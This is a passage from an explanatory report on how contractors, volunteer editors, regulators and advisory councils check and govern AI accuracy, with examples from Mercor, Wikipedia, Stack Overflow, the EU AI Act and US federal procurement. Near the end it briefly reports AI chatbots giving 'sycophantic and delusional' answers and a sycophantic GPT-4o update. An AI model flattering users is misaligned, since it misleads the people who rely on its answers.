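AI companies also hire subject experts, often through marketplaces such as Mercor. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025 and that its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. An AI system interviews applicants, and Mercor's staff then review their applications (Fortune, 2026). By October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers (PYMNTS, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, 2026).

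| Work | Hourly pay | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalLogic generalist rater, 2025 | From $16 | Casilli |
| GlobalLogic "super rater", 2025 | From $21 | Casilli |
| Bilingual expert on Mercor, January 2026 | $10 | Fortune |
| Finance expert on Mercor, January 2026 | Up to $150 | Fortune |
| Dermatologist on Mercor | Up to $250 | Mint |
| Civil rights lawyer, October 2026 | $400 | PYMNTS |

Whether a specialist is worth the money depends on how often ordinary raters get the question right. If each verdict takes 15 minutes, a dermatologist at $250 an hour costs $62.50 per verdict and a rater at $16 an hour costs $4, so one dermatologist costs about as much as fifteen raters. Suppose the dermatologist is right 90% of the time and the raters judge independently. If each rater is right 70% of the time, the majority of the fifteen is right 95% of the time, and the raters are better value. If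 each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time, and at 40% only 21%, so in both cases the dermatologist is better value.

Specialists also increasingly write the standards for judging answers. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a former journalist called Katya on a Mercor project where several hundred people wrote questions for a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. Supervisors referred to the company they were working for only as "the client". The project stopped two days after Katya joined, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over.

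Contractors on a secret project may never see their criteria applied, unlike the physicians whose rubrics became HealthBench. They can't check whether the client misunderstood or dropped a criterion, and they can't warn the public if the product ignores their advice.

Experts can also be made to rush. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert whose client drastically cut the time for each task, withheld pay for tasks that overran and tripled the workforce. Mercor requires time-tracking software, partly to stop contractors from using AI to criticise AI, and a spokeswoman told Mint that it had caught some doing so. When contractors do this, the client pays for an independent opinion but gets one that may share the model's mistakes.

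Monitoring also puts contractors' privacy at risk. At least seven class actions followed a data breach at Mercor, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs claim that the breach exposed interview recordings, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers. Mercor strongly disputes these claims. Meta paused its work with the company while it investigated.

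### Wikipedia's editors

Wikipedia's volunteers have far more power than these contractors, because they write the encyclopedia and can remove what others add. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the site, controls the software. In June 2025 it announced a two-week trial of summaries written by Cohere's AI model Aya at the top of articles on the mobile site.

According to ActuIA, a news site about AI, the trial would have offered summaries to 10% of mobile users, with a yellow banner marking them as unverified. In an earlier test, 8% of visitors clicked on a summary and 75% of respondents found the option useful. These figures are some evidence of demand, but they don't show that the summaries were accurate. A reader who needs a simple summary of an article about dopamine is unlikely to notice a subtle error in the summary.

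The editors' response was overwhelmingly hostile. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* reports that one editor warned of "immediate and irreversible harm" to readers and to Wikipedia's reputation. Others wrote "Yuck", and Neowin's *Wikipedia suffers backlash from human editors over AI summaries, prompting feature pause* quotes several of these comments.

A more substantial objection was that editors would have no control over the summaries. Editors can normally correct any sentence in an article, but the Foundation's project page, MediaWiki's *Lecture/Web/Expériences de découverte de contenu/Résumés d'articles simples*, describes a test that would only display the summaries. A later experiment would study ways of editing them. One editor compared this to giving one colleague with known faults the top of every article and nobody else any control over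 the text.

The Foundation paused the trial a day later. It told 404 Media that it had wanted to make complex articles accessible to readers of different levels, and to learn what kind of community moderation would keep humans central. It might have met less resistance if it had started with the moderation, for example by having editors approve or reject summaries of a few hundred popular technical articles. The rejections would also have shown how often the model made mistakes.

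The episode shows that volunteers can stop a feature when the site depends on their work, but it is poor evidence about the summaries' accuracy. Stopping the feature may also have hurt readers who struggle with long articles, and who had little say in a discussion among experienced editors.

Wikipedia's volunteer editors could make rules for articles without the Wikimedia Foundation's permission. In August 2025, editors of the English edition agreed that administrators could delete AI-generated articles without the usual week of discussion if there were clear signs that no human had reviewed them, such as a chatbot's remarks to its user or references to publications that don't exist. In November they adopted a guideline against generating new articles from scratch with a language model. In March 2026 they prohibited using these models to generate or rewrite article text, with exceptions for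 light copyediting and translation.

The quick-deletion rule suits a community with limited time. Someone can generate an article in a minute, while checking its references may take an hour, so editors need signs they can recognise quickly. But those signs identify careless use of AI and are a weaker guide to accuracy. Editors who rely on them can miss a false statement that cites a real book, and a wider ban is hard to enforce against someone who tidies up the text.

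### Stack Overflow's moderators

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, faced the same problem earlier. In December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, its volunteer moderators banned answers written with it, explaining that such answers were often wrong, looked plausible and took almost no effort to post. Samia Kabir and colleagues at Purdue University later examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 of the site's questions and found incorrect information in 52% of them. In their user study, participants overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time. Models then were much weaker than today's, so these figures help explain the ban but are less useful as a guide to current tools.

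The ban required moderators to decide who had used AI. In May 2023 the company that owns the site restricted them from removing answers or suspending users on that suspicion, arguing that they were punishing too many innocent people. The worry was legitimate. Suppose that 10% of answers come from AI, and that a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the human ones. Then

$$\frac{0.9\times 0.05}{0.9\times 0.05+0.1\times 0.9}\approx 33\%$$

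of the flagged answers have a human author. Moderators replied that they didn't rely on detectors alone and that the company's estimates were wrong. Many of them went on strike in June. In August the two sides agreed on which signs would justify removing an answer.

Moderators could reject individual answers, but the site's owner could change the grounds for rejection. The moderators regained part of their power only by stopping work, which left users without much of the site's usual moderation for two months.

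In May 2024 the company announced a partnership that would give OpenAI access to the site's content. Some users tried to delete or deface their answers in protest. The site restored the answers and suspended some of the accounts. Contributors had published their work under a licence that allowed reuse, so they had little legal ground to object. But unlike the teaching consultants, who knew they were training a chatbot, many contributors hadn't expected this kind of reuse when they wrote their answers.

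### Languages with few qualified checkers

Greenlandic has fewer than 60,000 speakers, so its Wikipedia has a much smaller pool of potential editors than the English edition, where thousands of active editors can argue about an AI-written article. Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2025 that Kenneth Wehr, a German who had learned Greenlandic, took over running the edition and found that people who didn't speak the language had produced almost all of its roughly 1,500 articles. Many had used machine translation. Some sentences were meaningless, and one article gave Canada a population of 41.

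Volunteers on four African-language Wikipedia editions told Judah that an estimated 40% to 60% of their editions' articles were uncorrected machine translations. Machine translation isn't the only cause of such problems. In 2020, readers discovered that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written a large part of the Scots edition.

A person who doesn't know a language can easily be misled when checking a translation. A common test is to translate the text back into English, but if the system has learned a wrong Greenlandic word for "inhabitant", it may turn that word back into "inhabitant", and the English will look correct. Asking a second model may not help, because both could have learned from the same faulty pages. For some small languages, Wikipedia supplies a large share of the text available online, so bad translations there can become training data for models that can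 then produce more of them.

Even one competent speaker can estimate what share of the articles have serious errors. Checking a random 100 of 1,500 articles would give that share to within about ten percentage points and, at 15 minutes each, take 25 hours. Rewriting every article at an hour each would take 1,500 hours, or almost a year of full-time work. Wehr asked Wikimedia to close the Greenlandic edition, and its language committee agreed. Closing it protects readers and future models from the worst pages but also removes the correct ones. Hardly any Greenlanders had taken part in the edition, so the case is weak evidence of what most of them wanted.

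Masakhane, a volunteer research community of African-language speakers, reported in 2020 that more than 400 participants had helped to build translation systems and tests for over 30 languages. Many participants had no formal training in the field, and much of the work was unpaid. Speakers evaluated the output for about a third of the languages. They could reject a translation that scored well on an automatic measure but that nobody would say, though they couldn't make a large company stop using it.

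Newer projects test general language models in a similar way. For *Global PIQA* (2025), 335 researchers from 65 countries wrote questions by hand in 116 language varieties. Each question is about an everyday physical task and has one right and one wrong solution, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Many of the questions involve local foods or customs. Leading models did well overall, but their accuracy was as much as 37 percentage points lower in some lower-resource languages.

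Writing questions directly in each language avoids one fault of translated tests, which can end up measuring how much a model knows about American life. But a choice between two short solutions is much easier to score than a long answer about a child's fever. To judge that answer, a developer needs someone who knows medicine and someone who can tell what a Greenlandic parent would understand by it. Few people can do both, and the $10 an hour that Mercor listed for bilingual experts won't attract many of them.

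A developer could divide the work between a physician and two Greenlandic speakers. The physician would approve the content in Danish or English, and the speakers would separately write down the instructions a parent would take from the Greenlandic answer. The physician could then compare their accounts with the approved advice. If one speaker understood "every six hours" and the other "six times a day", the developer would know that the translation was unsafe, even if nobody on its staff could read Greenlandic.

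## Laws, contracts and company bodies: what power participants are given

A developer can still release a medical answer that two Greenlandic speakers have reported as unsafe. Whether the speakers can do anything about that depends on the laws, contracts and company rules that set out their role. To compare these texts, it helps to ask who takes part, who appoints them, what they may see, whether anyone must follow their view, and whether accuracy is part of their remit.

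### Advisers under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Act gives outsiders several ways to take part.

| Role | Who takes part | Who appoints them | What they may see | Does their view bind? | Is accuracy in scope? |
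|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory forum | 174 members from industry, civil society and academia | The Commission | No right to company data | No | Yes, as far as the Act covers it |
| Scientific panel | 60 independent experts | The Commission | Company documents, if the AI Office agrees | No, but the AI Office must consider its alerts | Mainly where errors create a large-scale risk |
| Commenting on the code of practice | About 1,000 participants | They volunteered | Drafts of the code | No | Mainly where errors create a large-scale risk |
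| Complaining | Any person or organisation | Nobody | Public information | No, but the authority must take complaints into account | For high-risk systems, from December 2027 |

More than 700 people and organisations applied to join the forum, according to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*. *Article 67* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests and limits membership to stakeholders with "recognised expertise in the field of AI". An election office could know a great deal about chatbots' mistakes and still not qualify, though the forum may invite others to its meetings. The forum elects its own co-chairs and publishes a yearly report, but the Act provides for it to write opinions only when the Commission or a board of national governments requests them.

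The forum also started late. Applications closed in September 2025. Seven months later, 30 organisations and several researchers complained in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* that the Commission still hadn't announced the members. They described the forum as the Act's only formal way of gathering advice from many kinds of stakeholder. The Commission named the members on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). By then the EU's governments and parliament had agreed to amend the Act and postpone its accuracy rules, so the forum couldn't advise them on the change.

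### What sixty experts can find out

The scientific panel has more power, because it can ask for companies' documents and issue formal warnings. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars panel members from working for an AI provider, or having a contract with one, if that could affect their independence. It also requires at least one national of each European Economic Area country where a suitable person applies, and allows no more than three from any one country. The members therefore partly resemble Europe's population, but they sit in a personal capacity rather than for their countries.

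To see a company's documents, the panel has to go through several steps:

1. The rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, gets permission from a third of the panel, which is 20 of its 60 members.
2. The rapporteur explains why the task is impossible without the documents, and why a smaller request wouldn't be enough.
3. The AI Office has two weeks from a complete request to decide whether it is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account.
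4. If it agrees, the Commission can demand the documents from the company. Only the rapporteur and two other members working on the task may read them.

If a majority of its members agree, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The European Commission's *Article 90* allows this when the panel suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or is powerful enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act or close the alert. The regulation doesn't require it to give reasons for closing an alert, though it must do so when it refuses a request for documents.

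An alert needs 31 votes, but at most three of the voters will have read any confidential documents behind it. The other 28 or more must rely on what those readers report or find their own evidence, so a large majority may be less informative than it looks. The experts can reduce this problem by testing the public version of the model themselves. Three members can also ask the chair to request a public-interest hearing with stakeholders, and the Commission must publish its conclusions.

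A wrong ballot deadline in one region would hardly count as a risk to the whole EU. The panel would have a better case if a popular model gave false voting rules in a dozen countries just before a European election. The Commission could then demand information or test the model. It could also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the amended law in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. To impose a fine, the Commission would first have to find that the provider had broken a rule or obstructed the investigation, and a wrong answer alone doesn't break the rules for general-purpose models.

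### A duty of accuracy, but not for most chatbots

*Article 15* of the Act requires "high-risk" systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" throughout their life. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and some built into products such as medical devices. In the instructions for use, providers must state the system's level of accuracy and how they measured it.

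Accuracy can be a misleading measure. If 5% of loan applications are fraudulent, a system that never flags one is 95% accurate. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage better benchmarks and measurement methods in cooperation with stakeholders and specialist bodies, which gives outsiders a chance to point out such problems. But the instructions are written for the bank that uses the system, and the loan applicant may never see them.

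These rules were due to apply in August 2026. The amended Act delays them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the change as a general pause, because many other obligations kept their original dates.

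Suppose a chatbot tells a Spanish voter the wrong deadline for requesting a postal vote. Anyone may report a breach of the EU AI Act to the authorities, but the voter would struggle to identify one. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk under the Act just because a voter asks it about ballots. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* doesn't accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers. Companies that build products on those models have a separate channel. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lists duties that include technical documentation, copyright, incident reports and risk evaluation, but not accurate answers.

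Since August 2026 the voter could complain if the chatbot hadn't disclosed that it was an AI, but not about a wrong answer. Reporting the deadline error to the developer or the election authority would probably be more useful.

### Who shaped the code of practice

Developers of general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that follow it have less paperwork and more legal certainty, as Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission appointed thirteen experts to write it, starting in September 2024, and invited about 1,000 participants to comment.

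Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the drafting process using interviews with insiders and leaked lobbying papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that model developers had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. Nearly half of the invited companies were American. Other participants submitted questions on a website in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. During meetings they could react with emojis but couldn't unmute themselves. They also said they never received the promised minutes of the developers' workshops.

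Picking the ten most popular questions is a poor way to use specialists. A question that only one participant understands, such as why an accuracy test fails in a particular language, will usually get one vote. The AI Office could have set aside a few places for unusual questions.

The Commission rejected the accusation. Its spokesman said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels, as Kroet (2025) reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. That is hard to reconcile with workshops that only developers could attend. Google, for its part, complained that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered developers. This may well have been true of the membership, but membership numbers are weak evidence of who had the drafters' attention.

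Some public-interest groups were unhappy with the process, but in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), the European consumer organisation BEUC thanked the chairs for their openness and for holding a workshop with civil society. The workshop came only after the third draft, however, and a participant from the human rights group Article 19 said the organisers had told them only minor changes were still possible.

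Questioning developers separately makes sense because they know how their models work and may not discuss security weaknesses in front of competitors, but that doesn't justify withholding the minutes. With a summary of the developers' arguments, the other participants could have responded before the next draft.

That draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that developers must assess to an optional list. Google and Microsoft had both asked for this change in identical words. The timing explains the suspicion that their lobbying caused the change, but doesn't prove it. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), an open letter to the Commission, objected that the draft had made protections for fundamental rights and children voluntary.

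Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, warned that language models systematically produce inaccurate information, and it later walked out. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes rules that require developers of the most advanced models to deal with large-scale dangers such as chemical weapons, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, but it doesn't list ordinary factual errors among those dangers.

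The campaign groups also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, about consultancies that the Commission had hired to support the drafting (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). One of them, Wavestone, had helped Microsoft introduce its AI assistant in French companies. Insiders said the consultants reviewed or summarised participants' written comments. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. Still, a summary can leave out an inconvenient point without anyone noticing. Publishing the original comments beside the summary would let participants check it.

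The finished code may also be difficult to correct. A member of the European Parliament complained that it seemed to exempt developers from the Act's duty to keep records of energy use. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Commission replied that it could only judge whether the code was adequate as a whole. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to explain why it couldn't assess individual parts. If the Commission is right, someone who finds a faulty clause about accuracy has no obvious way to get it changed.

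### Truthfulness as a condition of federal contracts

The most direct US federal rule on truthfulness in AI concerns what the government buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order President Trump signed in July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be "truth-seeking", which means they answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be "ideologically neutral", which means they don't manipulate answers in favour of what the order calls dogmas, such as diversity, equity and inclusion.

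In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply this. Vendors must supply basic documents about a model and give users a way to report answers that break the principles. If a vendor doesn't fix a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

The federal rules cover accuracy far more directly than the AI Act does for chatbots, but they give outsiders a much smaller role. Users can report an answer, and the vendor and the agency then decide what to do about it. Neither the order nor the memorandum sets up an independent panel to rule on disputed facts.

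Critics, including Senator Edward Markey, objected that the government was using contracts to impose its own politics on AI companies. The order gives them some grounds. One of its examples of ideological distortion, an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, can be checked against history. But the order also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it associates with the dogma. Some experiments that sent employers identical CVs under different names have found racial discrimination in hiring. A vendor worried about its contract might make a model vaguer about such results, even though the truth-seeking principle requires the model to report them.

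The defence of the order is that the government, like any buyer, may decide what to buy. The order says that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private marketplace, and companies remain free to sell other models to everyone else. A statistics agency would reasonably refuse a chatbot that invents figures. This is a good reason to let the government demand accuracy, but a weaker reason to let officials decide which concepts are dogma. A company may also find it cheaper to adjust one model for all its customers than to maintain a separate version for the government. An agency could reduce the risk by having outside specialists judge disputed answers without knowing which side the vendor or the government had taken.

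In December 2025 attorneys general from dozens of US states and territories wrote to 13 AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" answers. They asked the companies to let independent auditors, including academics and civil society groups, test models before release and publish the results without the company's approval. That would have given auditors more freedom than the EU's scientific panel has. The letter creates no legal duty, so it relies on the attorneys general's power to sue under consumer protection laws, and a court would have to agree that a flattering answer was unlawful.

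Two California bills introduced in 2025, AB 1405 and SB 813, concerned AI auditors. In its original form, AB 1405 would have made auditors register with the state and let the public report them for misconduct. The original version of SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI systems, giving developers of certified systems some protection in lawsuits over injuries. Such protection gives developers a reason to accept outside scrutiny, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. A state could counter this by publishing how often the systems each certifier approved later turned out to be faulty.

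### Councils that companies appoint

Companies can also give outsiders power voluntarily. The table applies the same five questions to four company bodies and to the users of models bought under the federal order.

| Role | Who takes part | Who appoints them | What they may see | Does their view bind? | Is accuracy in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users under the federal order | Mostly government staff | Nobody | The model's answers | No | Yes |
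| Google's ethics council, 2019 | Eight outside experts | Google | It never met | No | Not specifically |
| OpenAI's council on well-being | Eight specialists in fields such as mental health | OpenAI | What OpenAI shows them | No | Where it affects well-being |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Company directors, with an outside professor as chair | OpenAI's board | Safety tests and briefings | Yes, it can hold back a release | Where errors threaten safety |
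| Consultation on Anthropic's constitution | Experts in fields such as law and philosophy | Anthropic | Draft text | No | Yes, as part of honesty |

Google announced its council in March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google had wanted a range of political opinion, but it had chosen every member itself, so none of them could answer the critics by saying they had been elected.

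OpenAI announced its council on well-being in October 2025, six months after the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The company said it remained responsible for its own decisions. Anthropic also asked outside experts to comment on the constitution it published in January 2026, but kept control of the text. Outsiders can't easily tell whether either arrangement improved the products, because neither company has published a full list of the advice it received and what it did with each point.

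None of these ethicists or outside advisers can stop a release, but OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. However, the committee's power comes from the company's own governance, and its job is to prevent serious harm, so it would be unlikely to hold back a model for getting Arizona's ballot deadline wrong. Anthropic has a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors, but they have no direct vote on a release.

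Advisers who have no veto can still resign in protest. In 2022 the police equipment company Axon announced that it was developing a drone armed with a Taser, after most of its AI ethics board had voted against even a limited trial. Nine of the twelve members resigned, and the company paused the project. The resignations probably worked because journalists covered them and the weapon was easy to understand. A resignation over an inadequate test of medical accuracy would attract less attention, and would leave fewer people inside the company who cared about the problem.

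### Participation-washing

The philosophical dispute over moral expertise has little effect on these bodies, because hardly any of them let ethicists or anyone else decide. Published research projects show a similar pattern. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Fernando Delgado and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 projects and distinguished between consulting people, including them, collaborating with them and letting them own the project. As noted earlier, it found that most participation is consultation, often about narrow details of a design the researchers had already chosen. Hardly any of the projects let participants decide whether to build the system.

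Academics publish a project as "participatory" when they are proud of that part of it, so ordinary commercial projects may well involve people even less. In *Going Public* (2023), a study from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners and experts about participation in commercial AI labs. The interviewees thought that involving the public could make AI more beneficial, but they described it as expensive and scattered among separate teams, and worried about exploiting participants. Companies also had little incentive to be open about their work. Twelve interviews can't show how common these problems are, but they help explain why well-meaning staff may achieve little.

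Mona Sloane and colleagues warned in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) against "participation-washing", in which companies could use participation to make a product look legitimate without sharing any power over it. They argued that inviting a few community members to a workshop doesn't make a system fair if the company can ignore what they say. They also pointed out that many people already take part in AI without recognition, for example by labelling images or producing data as they use a website, and wanted companies to acknowledge this as work and pay for it.

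Consultation can find errors even when nobody has to follow the advice. An official who tells a developer that Arizona counts calendar days helps every voter who asks later, whatever the developer's motives for listening. This holds when the correction is easy to make. It is less reassuring when fixing the problem would delay a launch or reduce the number of users, because the company then has a reason not to act on the advice.

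People can have a binding say over whether a company must publish its error rates, or whether it may use a chatbot to advise benefit claimants, without voting on what the benefit rules are. Another reply is that binding votes by lay people would be worse, because if most participants believed an outdated rule, their mistake would become the chatbot's official answer. That is a strong argument against voting on facts, which Sloane and colleagues weren't asking for.

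Vetoes have costs of their own. Suppose ten outside bodies can each block a release, and each wrongly objects to a sound model 5% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them blocks it is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%$$

A company in that position would try to appoint bodies that never object. It might more readily accept outsiders who could delay a release for two weeks, see the test results and publish their objections. Those objections would be public before anyone used the model, and a mistaken one would delay the release by only two weeks.
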